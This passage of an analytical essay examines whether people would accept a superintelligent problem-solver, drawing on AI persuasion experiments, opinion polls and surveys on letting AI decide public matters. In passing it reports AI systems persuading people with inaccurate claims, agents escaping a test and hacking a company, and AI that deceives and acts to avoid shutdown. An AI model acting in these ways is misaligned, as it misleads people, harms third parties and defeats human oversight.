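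The study wasn't an experiment, so developers who adopt AI may differ from others in ways the comparison misses, although the economists found no sign that the two groups were already diverging before adoption. Their data also leave out software that companies build for their own use. The results give some support to both sides. Developers adopted the tools within a few years, which counts against the idea that AI must spread slowly, but much less of the benefit reached users. The bottleneck also eased somewhat, as autocomplete alone raised releases by 10 percent and the increase reached 30 percent once developers had agents that could take over some of the later stages.

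### Could a superintelligence persuade people?

If unions, ministers and voters are the obstacle, a superintelligence might persuade them, bargain with them, or design institutions that give them a reason to cooperate. This reply has some merit, since negotiating the Montreal Protocol and persuading heads of state to vaccinate their people took intelligence.

There is now good evidence that AI can persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human, and then rated it again. AI moved them 4.6 points further than elite debaters did. The debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing,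 and could win up to £1,000. Among participants who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a chat about something else, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by less than 7 pence.

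AI seems to persuade people better than debaters do mainly by saying more. When researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell the two apart.

The effect also faded. In the political experiments, it fell from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points 5 to 10 months later. The effect on donations could no longer be detected after about four and a half months. A water project takes years, and a mayor needs support throughout. An AI system could talk to the residents again every month, but the tannery's owner could use one too. The participants had also volunteered for online studies and had little to lose by changing their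 minds. More facts may not persuade a union leader whose members could lose their jobs.

Bargaining also requires a credible offer. A solver might work out that the union would accept automation in return for ten years of guaranteed wages. But if the council has broken such promises before, even a brilliant negotiator won't get the union to believe this one. The union might believe it if a court would enforce the contract. The Montreal Protocol's members backed their promises with penalties and money, and a better-drafted treaty with neither would probably have achieved less.

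Intelligence can sometimes make up for a lack of trust by making cheating easier to detect. In 2018 scientists measuring the air reported that emissions of a banned CFC were rising again, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. An AI system that could detect such violations quickly would make many agreements more credible. It might also come up with new designs for treaties or water utilities. Governments would still have to adopt them, and those who benefit from the present arrangements would still object.

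A superintelligence might become far more persuasive than the systems Hackenburg and colleagues tested, perhaps so persuasive that hardly anyone could resist it. Political opposition would then no longer block its plans. But if residents agree to a plan because an AI has overwhelmed them with claims they can't check, it is hard to say that they chose the plan and the AI merely carried it out.

### What each does best

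If intelligence becomes cheap and plentiful, the other inputs will become more valuable, because a lack of them will hold projects up. That is a reason to keep funding them now. *What Happens When 'Superintelligence' Doesn't Appear in a Few Months?* (Donovan, 2025) criticises people who would leave problems such as climate change to a future superintelligence. Donovan's remark that AI models are bad at mathematics is out of date. But he also argues that a superintelligence would still need observations of the world, and that cutting investment in science now can destroy the instruments and disperse the people needed to make those observations. AlphaFold's dependence on old laboratory data supports this argument.

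The table compares what AI and conventional institutions can each contribute to the problems above.

| Problem | Binding constraint | What AI does best | What institutions do best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mathematics | Ideas for proofs | Finds proofs and writes them in a form a computer can check | Mathematicians choose worthwhile questions and make sense of the answers |
| Protein structure | Data at first, then prediction | Predicts new shapes from known ones | Publicly funded science collects and shares the data |
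| Alzheimer's disease | Knowledge of the cause, and slow evidence from patients | Could choose better drugs to test and find early signs of the disease | Hospitals run the trials, and regulators judge the results |
| Smallpox after about 1950 | Money, staff and commitment from governments | Could have spotted how outbreaks spread and planned deliveries | Governments pay and vaccinate, and WHO coordinates them |
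| Ozone layer | Agreement to give up CFCs | Could have warned earlier, designed substitutes and detected cheating | Treaties penalise countries that stay out, and companies make the substitutes |
| Software | Human review, and perhaps users' attention | Writes code | Firms decide what to release, and markets show what people use |
| Clean water in poor cities | Money, and people who gain from the present system | Could cut costs and suggest deals | Governments raise money, and courts and police enforce the deals |

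## Surveys on whether superintelligence should be built

A few pollsters have asked people whether anyone should build a superintelligence. Most pollsters have asked about "AI" instead, which many respondents probably take to mean chatbots. These general polls are still relevant, because someone who thinks AI does more harm than good now is unlikely to want a much more powerful version soon.

### Good for me, bad for society

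According to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026), 57 percent of Americans think AI is bad for society and 42 percent think it is good. ABC News, the Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults from October 9 to 13, 2026, using a panel that Ipsos recruits at random. The critics also felt more strongly, with 17 percent calling AI extremely bad for society and 2 percent calling it extremely good.

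Respondents were slightly more positive about AI's effect on them personally than on society, with 50 percent calling the personal effect good and 49 percent bad. So at least 8 percent of Americans seem to think AI is good for them but not for society. Such a person might use a chatbot every day and still vote against building more powerful systems.

Americans were also more likely to believe in AI's dangers than in its benefits. In the same poll, 65 percent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 62 percent saw a high risk that people would lose the ability to make decisions without it. Only 34 percent saw a big chance that it would make everyday tasks easier, and only 20 percent saw a big chance that it would make people more productive. But the benefits ABC News lists are about convenience, work and American dominance, and a developer would object that they leave out medicine.

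The results look quite different when people can say they aren't sure. Ipsos also surveyed 1,277 adults online for Reuters in a four-day poll that ended on September 20. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 39 percent said AI was having a negative impact on society and 11 percent a positive one. The other half weren't sure or didn't answer, compared with about 1 percent who gave neither answer in the ABC poll. The wording differed too, but the comparison suggests that about half of Americans have no firm view. If so, more of this group call AI good than bad when pressed, because the "good" share is 31 points higher in the ABC poll and the "bad" share only 18 points higher.

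Views of AI can also change quickly. Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025) asked whether AI programs like ChatGPT are good or bad for America. In July 2025, 48 percent said good and 28 percent bad, but by mid-December the figures were 41 and 40 percent. Gallup (2026) likewise found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults. In ABC's poll, 65 percent of Americans under 30 said AI is bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over, so opposition may not fade as a younger generation grows up with the technology.

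### Slower, but faster than China

Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64 percent of American adults think AI is developing too fast, 27 percent think the pace is about right and 8 percent think it is too slow. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC surveyed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 points.

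This result seems more reliable than the ones about good and bad. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports almost the same share, 63 percent, for February. Pew let people say they weren't sure, and 16 percent did, but this seems to have lowered the shares for the other two answers and not the share for "too quickly." In the months between the polls, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another company, and leaders of several AI companies called for a slowdown. Those events hardly changed the share of Americans who think AI is moving too fast, perhaps because most had already made up their minds.

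CBS News and the polling company YouGov surveyed 2,051 adults from September 16 to 18, 2026. *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that very few wanted to stop AI completely. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others. But most also thought that AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, and that the United States must develop it faster than China does.

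On balance, the respondents thought AI creates more problems than it solves. That gives them some reason to doubt promises of a general problem-solver, because the companies offering to build one also make today's AI. The doubt is reasonable even though an advocate could reply that a general problem-solver would be a different product, one that by definition solves more problems than it creates.

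It is hard to slow down and stay ahead of China unless China slows down too, and such rivalry can lead states to build systems that neither wants. When Reuters and Ipsos made people choose in September, 73 percent said it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly, and 23 percent said it was more important to stay ahead of the rest of the world. Few people would reject "safely and responsibly", so the wording probably exaggerates the gap. But the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe had a similar result. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said this about competing with China.

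### How many people fear extinction

Polls released within a few weeks of each other give very different pictures of how many people fear that AI threatens humanity. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, reports that 73 percent of Americans are concerned about a possible threat to human survival. A week later, Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reported that 62 percent of registered voters think AI could get out of control and risk humankind's future. In the ABC poll, 33 percent saw a high risk that AI would cause human extinction.

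These figures are consistent. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent might well worry about it and agree that it could happen without calling the risk high. In the middle case of Jones's model of risk and growth, growth of 10 percent a year would not quite justify a 5 percent chance of extinction. So if people thought about the gamble as Jones does, probably more than the 33 percent who see a high risk would reject it.

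The 62 percent is also roughly what Reuters and Ipsos found in August 2025. If fear of extinction has stayed level while general opinion of AI has soured, worry about jobs may well be driving the change. Reuters reports that 84 percent of voters see AI as a threat to American workers, and CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are more pessimistic about it in other ways. These people would still fear a superintelligence that was certain never to kill anyone, since it could presumably do their jobs.

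### Polls about superhuman AI

Just before the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligent AI. This is the newest result on superintelligence specifically. Some of these voters might accept a public or international project instead, so the result does not quite measure opposition to the technology itself.

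A survey from the previous autumn is much more detailed. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, summarised the views of 2,000 American adults in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025). The consulting firm Bryson Gillette ran the survey by text message and through an online panel between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Its full report is *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025).

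The firm told respondents that superhuman AI would far exceed the best people at virtually every mental task. Its examples included making scientific discoveries beyond the reach of human researchers and running complex global systems better than human institutions do. This is about as close as any pollster has come to describing a general problem-solver. Another example, outmanoeuvring human organisations, perhaps in a military campaign, sounds much less beneficial. Respondents then read that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

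They also considered "expert-level" AI, which would match skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks. The answers on how companies should develop each kind were as follows.

| Answer | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it | 17% | 30% |
| Develop it only once it is confirmed safe and controllable | 40% | 34% |
| Answers in between | 22% | 16% |
| Develop it through normal business, or as fast as possible | 17% | 16% |

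The Future of Life Institute emphasises that only 5 percent of Americans want superhuman AI as quickly as possible, and treats this as the level of support for what AI companies are doing now. That is a little unfair to the companies, because about 11 percent more would leave its development to normal business processes. Even so, only about one American in six is happy for companies to build it under present conditions.

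Many people who would stop or delay superhuman AI also see potential benefits in it. The most popular argument for developing it was that it could solve all major scientific challenges, which 67 percent called a good reason. Since 64 percent chose one of the two most cautious answers, that nobody should build it yet or at all, at least 31 percent must have chosen a cautious answer and also called this a good reason to develop it.

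Support also depends on how ambitious the promised benefit is. Eighty-three percent thought curing diseases was a good reason to go ahead with expert-level AI, but only 58 percent thought "ending disease, aging, and death" was a good reason to go ahead with superhuman AI, and 22 percent called it a bad one. Some may have been reacting to the more powerful AI, but others probably don't want to end death. Amodei's intuition that everyone wants to save children from preventable diseases is probably right, but not everyone wants everything a superintelligence might do in the name of health.

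### If someone proved it safe

Most respondents oppose building superhuman AI now, but a majority might accept it if it were proven safe. The institute's headline figure of 64 percent combines the 30 percent who say it should never be built with the 34 percent who would wait for proof of safety. If somebody provided that proof, the 34 percent would let development go ahead. Together with the 16 percent who already accept it and the 16 percent in between, as many as 66 percent might then go along with it.

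Respondents who chose "only once it is confirmed safe" may be willing to allow superintelligence without wanting it. Some may have chosen that answer because they expect that nobody will ever confirm it is safe. A pollster could learn more by asking people to suppose the system has been proven safe, and then asking whether they want it and what they would want it to do.

The 30 percent of respondents who said never are stronger evidence against the claim that everyone would want a general problem-solver. They represent about 80 million American adults, and they rejected an answer that would have allowed the system once it was safe. A few may distrust any proof of safety. Others may object to what even a safe system would do, since 65 percent of respondents thought that replacing human decision-making was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, almost as many as the 66 percent who thought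 the same of possible human extinction.

The survey also tested what people know about AI. Of those who scored highest, 72 percent chose one of the two most cautious answers on superhuman AI, compared with 49 percent of those who scored lowest. But the test partly measured how many warnings about AI respondents had heard, because it gave points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to avoid being shut down, which people learn from such warnings. The gap therefore may not mean that people turn against superintelligence as they learn more about it. Respondents who rated their own knowledge as advanced, or who worked in technology, tended to be less cautious.

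Respondents seem to have been making up their minds as they answered. Among those who work in AI, 52 percent supported unrestricted development and an even larger share supported heavily regulated development, so at least a few must have supported both. When people agree with whatever a pollster proposes, the 64 percent of all respondents who supported an "immediate pause" is weaker evidence than it looks. The choice between never, later and now is better evidence, because people had to pick one.

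The institute believes this was the first large public survey about systems of this kind, but the AI Policy Institute, another group that favours regulation, had asked American voters about superintelligence in 2023. In that poll, which Vox reported, 63 percent wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligent AI. The poll is too old to show what people think now, but it suggests that opposition began well before AI agents started breaking into companies.

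### The Statement on Superintelligence

On October 22, 2025, three days after publishing its survey, the Future of Life Institute released a petition, the Statement on Superintelligence. The proposed ban would prohibit developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. More than 100,000 people have signed the petition, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry, and political opponents such as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

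The petition and the polls measure different things. A pollster tries to choose people at random, and also records the answers of those who disagree or don't care. People decide for themselves whether to sign a petition, and nobody counts those who read it and don't sign. A petition demanding superintelligence by next year might also collect 100,000 signatures. So the number of signers can't show what share of the public wants a ban, and a poll of 2,000 well-chosen respondents is better evidence of that.

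The list of names shows a commitment that a poll can't, because a scientist who publicly asks for a ban on the goal of her own field risks her reputation and perhaps her funding. Poll respondents take no such risk and may soon forget the subject. The list also shows that some leading experts share the public's worry, and that it isn't confined to one political party.

The petition also requires public agreement in addition to safety, so a system that every scientist considered safe would still have to wait if most people didn't want it. Haggstrom similarly asks for the consent of a solid majority. But the petition leaves open how strong the public buy-in has to be and which countries it has to come from. If Americans rejected superintelligence and Indians accepted it, both sides could claim public support.

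### Richer and poorer countries

Countries will quite likely disagree, because their people feel very differently about AI. In the spring of 2025, the Pew Research Center asked adults in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. In the median country, 34 percent were more concerned than excited, 16 percent were more excited than concerned, and 42 percent felt both equally. About half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned, but only 16 percent of South Koreans were. South Korea is also rich and uses a lot of technology, so wealth alone can't explain the difference.

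People in poorer countries tend to be more hopeful about AI. The United Nations Development Programme surveyed 21 countries around the end of 2024. In those with low or medium levels of development, 70 percent of people expected AI to make them more productive. In the ABC poll, only 20 percent of Americans saw a big chance of AI making people more productive, although that question was more demanding. Surveys in 2026 again found optimism in Nigeria, Vietnam, India and Brazil, and pessimism in many rich countries.

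Some of this hope is reasonable. An American may compare an AI doctor with her own doctor, but for a villager in Nigeria the alternative may be a day's journey to a clinic. Poorer people also have more to gain from growth, which in Jones's model justifies accepting more risk.

Some of the hope may also come from knowing less about AI. Pew found that about half of adults in Japan, Germany and France had heard or read a lot about it, compared with fewer than one in six in India and Kenya. Views in India and Kenya may change once AI affects people's jobs, as American views seem to have done, or people there may become more enthusiastic once they have used it.

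Surveys also differ in whom they reach. Ipsos (2026) interviewed about 21,000 adults in 21 countries for Google in September and October 2025, at almost the same time as the Future of Life Institute's survey. Google has as much interest in finding enthusiasm as the institute has in finding alarm. Ipsos conducted the interviews online, which in India or Brazil leaves out people without internet access, who are mostly poorer and may have benefited less from technology so far. Results also depend on the question, because people can expect AI to be useful and still worry about it. Brazil looks optimistic in the 2026 surveys, but in Pew's 2025 survey nearly half of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, almost as many as in the United States.

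These surveys asked about AI, not superintelligence. A Nigerian farmer who looks forward to an app that identifies crop diseases has given no opinion on a machine that could run his country's economy. He also has little say in whether such a machine is built, because the companies building them are mostly in the United States, where the public is among the most worried about AI, and in China, which Pew's survey did not cover.

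## Surveys on what people would ask of AI and what they would let it decide

Polls about building a superintelligence only measure whether people accept or reject it, but several large surveys in 2025 and 2026 covered what people would want AI to do and how much they would let it decide. The answers varied greatly depending on whether the question was about someone's own life, the world, or who makes the rules.

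### What 80,508 people wished for

In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with an account on its chatbot, Claude, to be interviewed by a version of Claude that asked a set list of questions and followed up on the answers. Within a week 80,508 people in 159 countries had taken part. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports their answers to the question "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?"

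The largest group, 18.8 percent, mainly wanted to do better work, with AI taking over the routine parts. Another 13.7 percent wanted to grow or feel better as a person, 13.5 percent wanted help organising their lives, 11.1 percent wanted more free time, and 9.7 percent wanted financial independence. About 7,600 people, or 9.4 percent, wanted AI to solve major problems of society such as disease, poverty and climate change. The rest mostly wanted to start a business, learn something or make art.

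These shares depend on how Anthropic counted. Claude put each person into a single category based on what they seemed to want most. Someone who talked at length about leaving work earlier and then mentioned a cure for malaria would probably count under free time. The 9.4 percent therefore covers only people for whom society's problems came first, and far more could want AI to solve them. The follow-up questions also affected the shares. The interviewer asked people what their wish would make possible for them, and many who had first mentioned productivity turned out to want evenings with their families. If it had asked what the wish would do for their town, some might have ended up in a different category.

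Anthropic counted each person under only one wish but under every worry they raised, 2.3 on average. About 22 percent worried about losing autonomy, for example because AI would make decisions without oversight. Because of the difference in counting, this share can't be compared directly with the share who wanted society's problems solved, which was about half as large.

Personal and public wishes also overlap. One person in the societal group, a software engineer in Poland, hoped AI would help find a cure for a daughter's neural disorder. Healthcare was the most common theme in this group, often among people who had been ill or had lost relatives. People in Central and South Asia were more likely than others to ask for help with learning, and some mentioned a shortage of teachers. The shortage is a public problem, but a private AI tutor lets one person get around it.

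The 9.4 percent therefore understates how much people's wishes concern problems a society could solve. But the respondents are among the world's keenest AI users, and the question let them wish for anything. If they mainly wanted AI to fix the world's problems, more than one in ten would presumably have said so.

### Choosing from a list

A survey of the general public that Anthropic (2026) published in June had very different results. The polling company YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over to choose their top three hopes for AI from a list of 17. Curing diseases like cancer or Alzheimer's came first at 48 percent, followed by helping people with disabilities at 36 percent. Making technological progress and making life easier tied for third at 23 percent. If people had chosen at random, about 18 percent would have picked each hope.

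Several differences between the studies could explain the contrast. The magic-wand question was about what AI would do "for you", which invites a personal answer. The American survey question was about hopes for AI in general, allowed three answers instead of one, and listed cures as an option, which people might not have thought of themselves. A nurse could answer the magic-wand question with "less paperwork" and then tick "curing diseases" on the list without changing her mind. The magic-wand respondents were Claude users around the world, while the survey respondents were Americans, many of whom hardly use AI.

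*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) shows that answers to an open question can leave out much of what people want. It analyses what 1,500 people wrote when a survey asked them to describe, in a few sentences, how an AI system should behave. Only 49 percent asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. Yet hardly anyone who didn't mention truthfulness can have wanted AI to lie to them. The paper treats such answers as "top of mind", meaning what comes to people first. By the same reasoning, most of the Claude users who wished for free time would probably also be glad if AI cured cancer.

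A list has the opposite fault, because respondents could tick a box without saying what they would give up for a cure, or whether they would still want it from a machine that also set their taxes. The 48 percent figure is good evidence that Americans want AI's help with medicine, but people who want that help may want only better software in research hospitals.

Both studies come from Anthropic, which sells AI. In the interview study, Anthropic acknowledges that participants already found Claude useful and that the interviewer asked about hopes before worries. Claude also asked the questions, sorted the answers and helped pick the quotations. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation* describes a workshop on AI and democracy where participants cautioned that an AI interviewer has power over the results, since it decides what to ask, what to remember and how to report what people said.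 The American survey is less vulnerable to this problem because YouGov conducted it and Anthropic weighted the answers to match the population. It also includes results that are unwelcome for an AI company, such as that 64 percent of Americans worry about AI taking jobs.

### From explaining a decision to making it

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that works to give the public a say in AI, runs online surveys called the Global Dialogues. Participants answer questions, give their reasons, and vote on each other's reasons. For the ninth round, in 2026, the organisation surveyed 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI and democracy.

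When the project asked respondents how they would most like their community to handle its decisions, 49.7 percent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide, and 3.7 percent chose an AI that decides on their behalf. Other questions in the same round covered roles for AI between these two.

| What the AI would do | Share in favour |
|---|---|
| Help people understand the issues while they decide | 49.7% |
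| Look for common ground whenever this might be useful | 38.0% |
| Apply existing rules to get a quick answer, instead of a longer meeting in person | 33.0% |
| Write a participant's arguments | 30.6% |
| Represent a participant's arguments | 26.6% |
| Find common ground that becomes the basis for new policy or rules | 13.5% |
| Attend a meeting in a participant's place | 9.5% |
| Decide on people's behalf | 3.7% |

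The questions differed in wording and in the alternatives they offered, so small gaps between rows mean little. But support clearly falls as the AI takes over more of the decision. The two rows about common ground are especially useful to compare because the AI does much the same work in both. Almost three times as many people want it to look for common ground as want the result to become the basis for rules.

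Many participants were open to AI in public life. When the project asked who should help people decide how to spend local taxes, 47.8 percent chose AI and 28.0 percent chose humans. AI also led for local services, routine administration and rules for online content. About 77 percent said they would be more likely to take part in a community decision if an AI report explained how it would affect their household, though saying so doesn't mean they would take part. An AI adviser is still by far the most popular version of a general problem-solver here, although about half the participants preferred some other arrangement.

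These people don't represent the world's population, and the project doesn't claim that they do. It finds them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 67 percent of them are under 35. They also tend to live in cities and spend a lot of time online. A sample like this probably makes the results too favourable to AI. In *European Tech Insights 2024* (2024), a survey of ten European countries by Spain's IE University, 34.8 percent of people aged 18 to 24 would trust an AI app to vote for them, compared with 8.8 percent of those aged 65 and over. If older people elsewhere are equally wary, the share of the world's adults who want AI to decide for their community may be lower than 3.7 percent.

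### Routine decisions under supervision

The same European survey also asked about decisions that officials make every day, mostly by applying rules that politicians have already set. An AI making these decisions would largely be carrying out policy. For each decision, people could accept a fully automatic AI, accept one with some human supervision, or oppose using AI at all.

| Decision | Fully automatic | With human supervision | Against |
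|---|---|---|---|
| Matching job seekers with jobs | 24.5% | 54.4% | 21.1% |
| Managing city traffic | 22.8% | 54.6% | 22.6% |
| Processing tax returns | 16.2% | 48.7% | 35.1% |
| Deciding who gets welfare, and how much | 12.4% | 46.2% | 41.4% |
| Assessing visa applications | 9.8% | 39.6% | 50.6% |
| Deciding who gets parole | 7.9% | 28.1% | 64.0% |

Europeans are much less willing to let AI make a decision when a mistake could ruin someone's life, as in parole, than when it would only cause a short delay, as in timing traffic lights. For every task, at least twice as many people accept a supervised AI as a fully automatic one. Countries differ a lot. In Romania 55.8 percent would accept AI in parole decisions, while in Britain 79.5 percent are against it.

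People want a similar check on AI that acts for them in their private lives. In the sixth Global Dialogue, about eight in ten participants preferred an AI that asks permission before it handles money, suggests medical steps or organises family life, even if asking makes it slower. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, 94 percent of those who use AI daily at work want a person to step in when it makes an error.

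Human supervision is a safeguard only if the supervisor can tell when something has gone wrong. A survey can't show whether people who accept "some human supervision" imagine an official who reads every file or one who approves a thousand files an hour.

### When the AI is more accurate

The ninth Global Dialogue partly tested whether people refuse to let AI decide only because they have seen chatbots make mistakes. The Collective Intelligence Project told participants to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even so, 65.8 percent said that it should never decide the rules everyone lives under, and 70.6 percent said that it should never set a criminal sentence.

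The most widely supported reason for leaving decisions to humans was that the decisions affect humans and don't affect the AI at all. At least 45 percent of every demographic group agreed with it. This is close to Estlund's argument that knowing best doesn't make anyone the boss, though the participants add that a ruler should have to live under its own rules. Making the AI more accurate wouldn't meet that requirement.

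Some participants may have been unable to imagine the accurate system. Among the Claude users whom Anthropic interviewed, 37 percent mentioned AI's unreliability as an obstacle to good decisions, and 22 percent mentioned AI as a help in making them. Most of those who complained had seen the errors themselves, and such experience is hard to set aside for a survey question. Others who said "never" may have noticed that accuracy doesn't settle whose interests the rules should serve.

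Accuracy is easier to judge in work tasks. In the American survey, Anthropic found that 75 percent of people thought AI was at least as good as humans at research. Yet nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own jobs, even for the tasks where they rated AI most highly, such as research and data analysis. People were more willing to involve AI in tasks they thought it did well, so better systems will probably win over some of those who now refuse. Others may have been worried about their wages, because a machine that does their work well is more likely to replace them.

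### Better than politicians, but still not wanted

In the ninth Global Dialogue, 36.6 percent of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives. That is ten times the share who want AI to decide for their community, so at least about nine in ten of those who agreed did not choose to have AI decide.

Much of the gap comes from the alternatives each question offers. One question compares AI with politicians, while the other also lets people choose to decide for themselves with some help, which half of them did. A person may prefer AI to politicians and still prefer to decide for themselves.

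Only 8.4 percent wanted a human to decide on their behalf. Most of those who turned down an AI ruler also turned down a human one, so they can't have been objecting only to machines or to the companies that own them. They seem to want to make the decision themselves. It is less certain that they would do so in practice, since nearly half said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say is that their view won't change anything. This could be an accurate description of local politics or an excuse for not taking part.

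However, no country can ask its citizens to settle every line of its tax code, so somebody else has to make some decisions. For those, the 3.7 percent is a poor guide, and a direct comparison between AI and politicians is more useful. IE University has made such comparisons in Europe for years. Bischof's *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* reports that in January 2019, a quarter of 2,500 adults in seven countries said they would prefer AI to politicians to make decisions about governing their country.

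Two years later, IE University asked 2,769 people in 11 countries about reducing the number of members of parliament and giving those seats to an AI with access to their data, according to NBC Washington. In Europe 51 percent were in favour, seemingly double the earlier share. In China 75 percent were in favour, while 60 percent of Americans were opposed. The university announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with robots, which is broader than what the survey asked. Anyone who mainly liked the idea of having fewer politicians also had a reason to say yes. When the university asked in 2024 about an app that would cast people's own votes, only 21.2 percent of Europeans said they would trust it.

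These surveys suggest that between a quarter and a half of Europeans will consider AI when the only alternative is a politician, and that the wording affects many people's answers. Diego Rubio, who directed the university's research centre in 2019, thought the result probably reflected a growing mistrust of governments and politicians. The surveys asked different questions, so they can't show whether support rose or fell.

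The Global Dialogues give his explanation some support. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that nearly 38 percent of respondents in the fourth round, in spring 2025, thought AI could decide better than their representatives. The share was 38 percent in the sixth round that August and 36.6 percent in the ninth. AI systems became far more capable during that time, so the share should have risen if people were mainly judging AI's abilities. It would stay level if they were mostly giving their opinion of politicians.

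In IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025), 90.3 percent of 3,010 adults in ten countries chose a human boss who sometimes makes mistakes over a flawless AI boss. A wish to decide for themselves can't explain this, because either boss would give the orders. Doubts about accuracy can't explain it either, if people accepted that the AI was flawless. Part of the appeal may be that a human boss can be persuaded, or doesn't notice every late arrival. But these Europeans preferred human bosses to AI far more strongly than the Europeans in the earlier surveys preferred human politicians. This adds to the evidence that much of the enthusiasm for AI government may come from what people think of the politicians it would replace, and that a country might lose that enthusiasm if it elected better ones.

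### Who would control it

Some people may trust an AI system and still refuse to give it power because of who controls it. In the 2025 rounds of the Global Dialogues, 55 percent of participants trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 percent trusted AI companies, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. Of the people and institutions in the survey, participants trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than chatbots. The project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* concludes that the open question is now who will control the AI that influences people's decisions.

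Trusting a chatbot to explain a lease or a blood test is a weak reason to let its maker run a town. A tenant can ignore bad advice or try another chatbot, but she has to pay the town's water charge. Pettit objects to even a kind master, and people who share his objection would also care about who commands the system. Some participants may have had a similar thought in plainer words.

The best check on these results is a survey of trust in public institutions by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports how confident people were that government agencies would achieve each of six good outcomes when using AI. On average, 43 percent were confident that services would fit people's needs better, and 42 percent that costs would fall. Fewer were confident that agencies would treat people fairly (35 percent), be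 open about how they use AI (34 percent) or protect personal data (32 percent). Only 37 percent were confident that humans would keep the final say in critical areas.

About 35 percent weren't confident of any of the six. The OECD calls this group "very skeptical", but it would include someone who answered "don't know" six times, so some of them may have no opinion. Others have good reasons for doubt. The report notes that the Dutch government used an algorithm that led to false fraud accusations against 26,000 families and singled out people with two nationalities or a migrant background.

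The OECD also found that people who trust their government tend to be more optimistic about its use of AI. This is compatible with the idea that distrust of politicians makes people want AI, because the OECD asked about the government's use of AI, and a person who distrusts politicians might like to see AI replace them but dread seeing them use it. Optimism was most strongly linked to confidence that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately. This suggests that people judge government AI largely by whether they expect someone to keep it under control.

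The link holds for individuals but not for whole countries. In Norway, where trust in institutions is usually high, more than 40 percent had low confidence in the government's use of AI. South Koreans and the Swiss were much more hopeful. The very sceptical group also makes up a larger share of older people, at 41 percent of those aged 50 and over compared with 24 percent of those under 30. This is further reason to think that the young participants in the Global Dialogues make the world look keener on AI than it is.

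None of this shows how much of the resistance is to whoever controls the AI and how much is to being ruled by a machine. A pollster could find out by describing the same accurate system to everyone and changing only who runs it, such as a company, the government or a board that residents elect and can dismiss. If support rose sharply for the elected board, the main obstacle would be who controls the system, which reforms could change, but if support stayed near 4 percent, such reforms would make little difference.

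It would currently be hard to find someone most Americans would trust to run a general problem-solving AI. When Anthropic asked Americans whom they trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, 43 percent named independent experts, the most trusted group. The federal government and international bodies were each named by 20 percent, state and local government by 19 percent, and AI companies by 15 percent.

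## Experiments that compare AI with human decision-makers

A person who tells a pollster that AI should never decide may object to the machine itself, its owner, its mistakes or the plan it might choose. Experiments can separate some of these reasons by assigning people to groups at random, changing one thing between the groups and comparing the results. Several teams have run such experiments on AI and collective decisions since 2019, although much of the AI they used or described is now several years old.

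### The same budget from politicians and from AI

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, tested whether people judge a decision differently when an AI makes it. In April 2019, they had 572 volunteers from a German research panel read a short text about the European Union's annual budget, with a chart of where the money goes. Only the end of the text differed between the three groups. One group read that EU politicians decide the budget, as they do now. The second read that an AI system decides it alone, and the third that an AI system proposes it and politicians pass it. The text presented both AI arrangements as hypothetical. Starke and Lünich registered their predictions in advance, so they couldn't pick their hypotheses to fit the results.

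The participants then used five-point scales to rate what they had read. The table shows how far each AI arrangement scored above or below politicians alone.

| What participants rated | AI alone | AI proposes, politicians pass |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens can take part and have influence | −0.49 | −0.26 |
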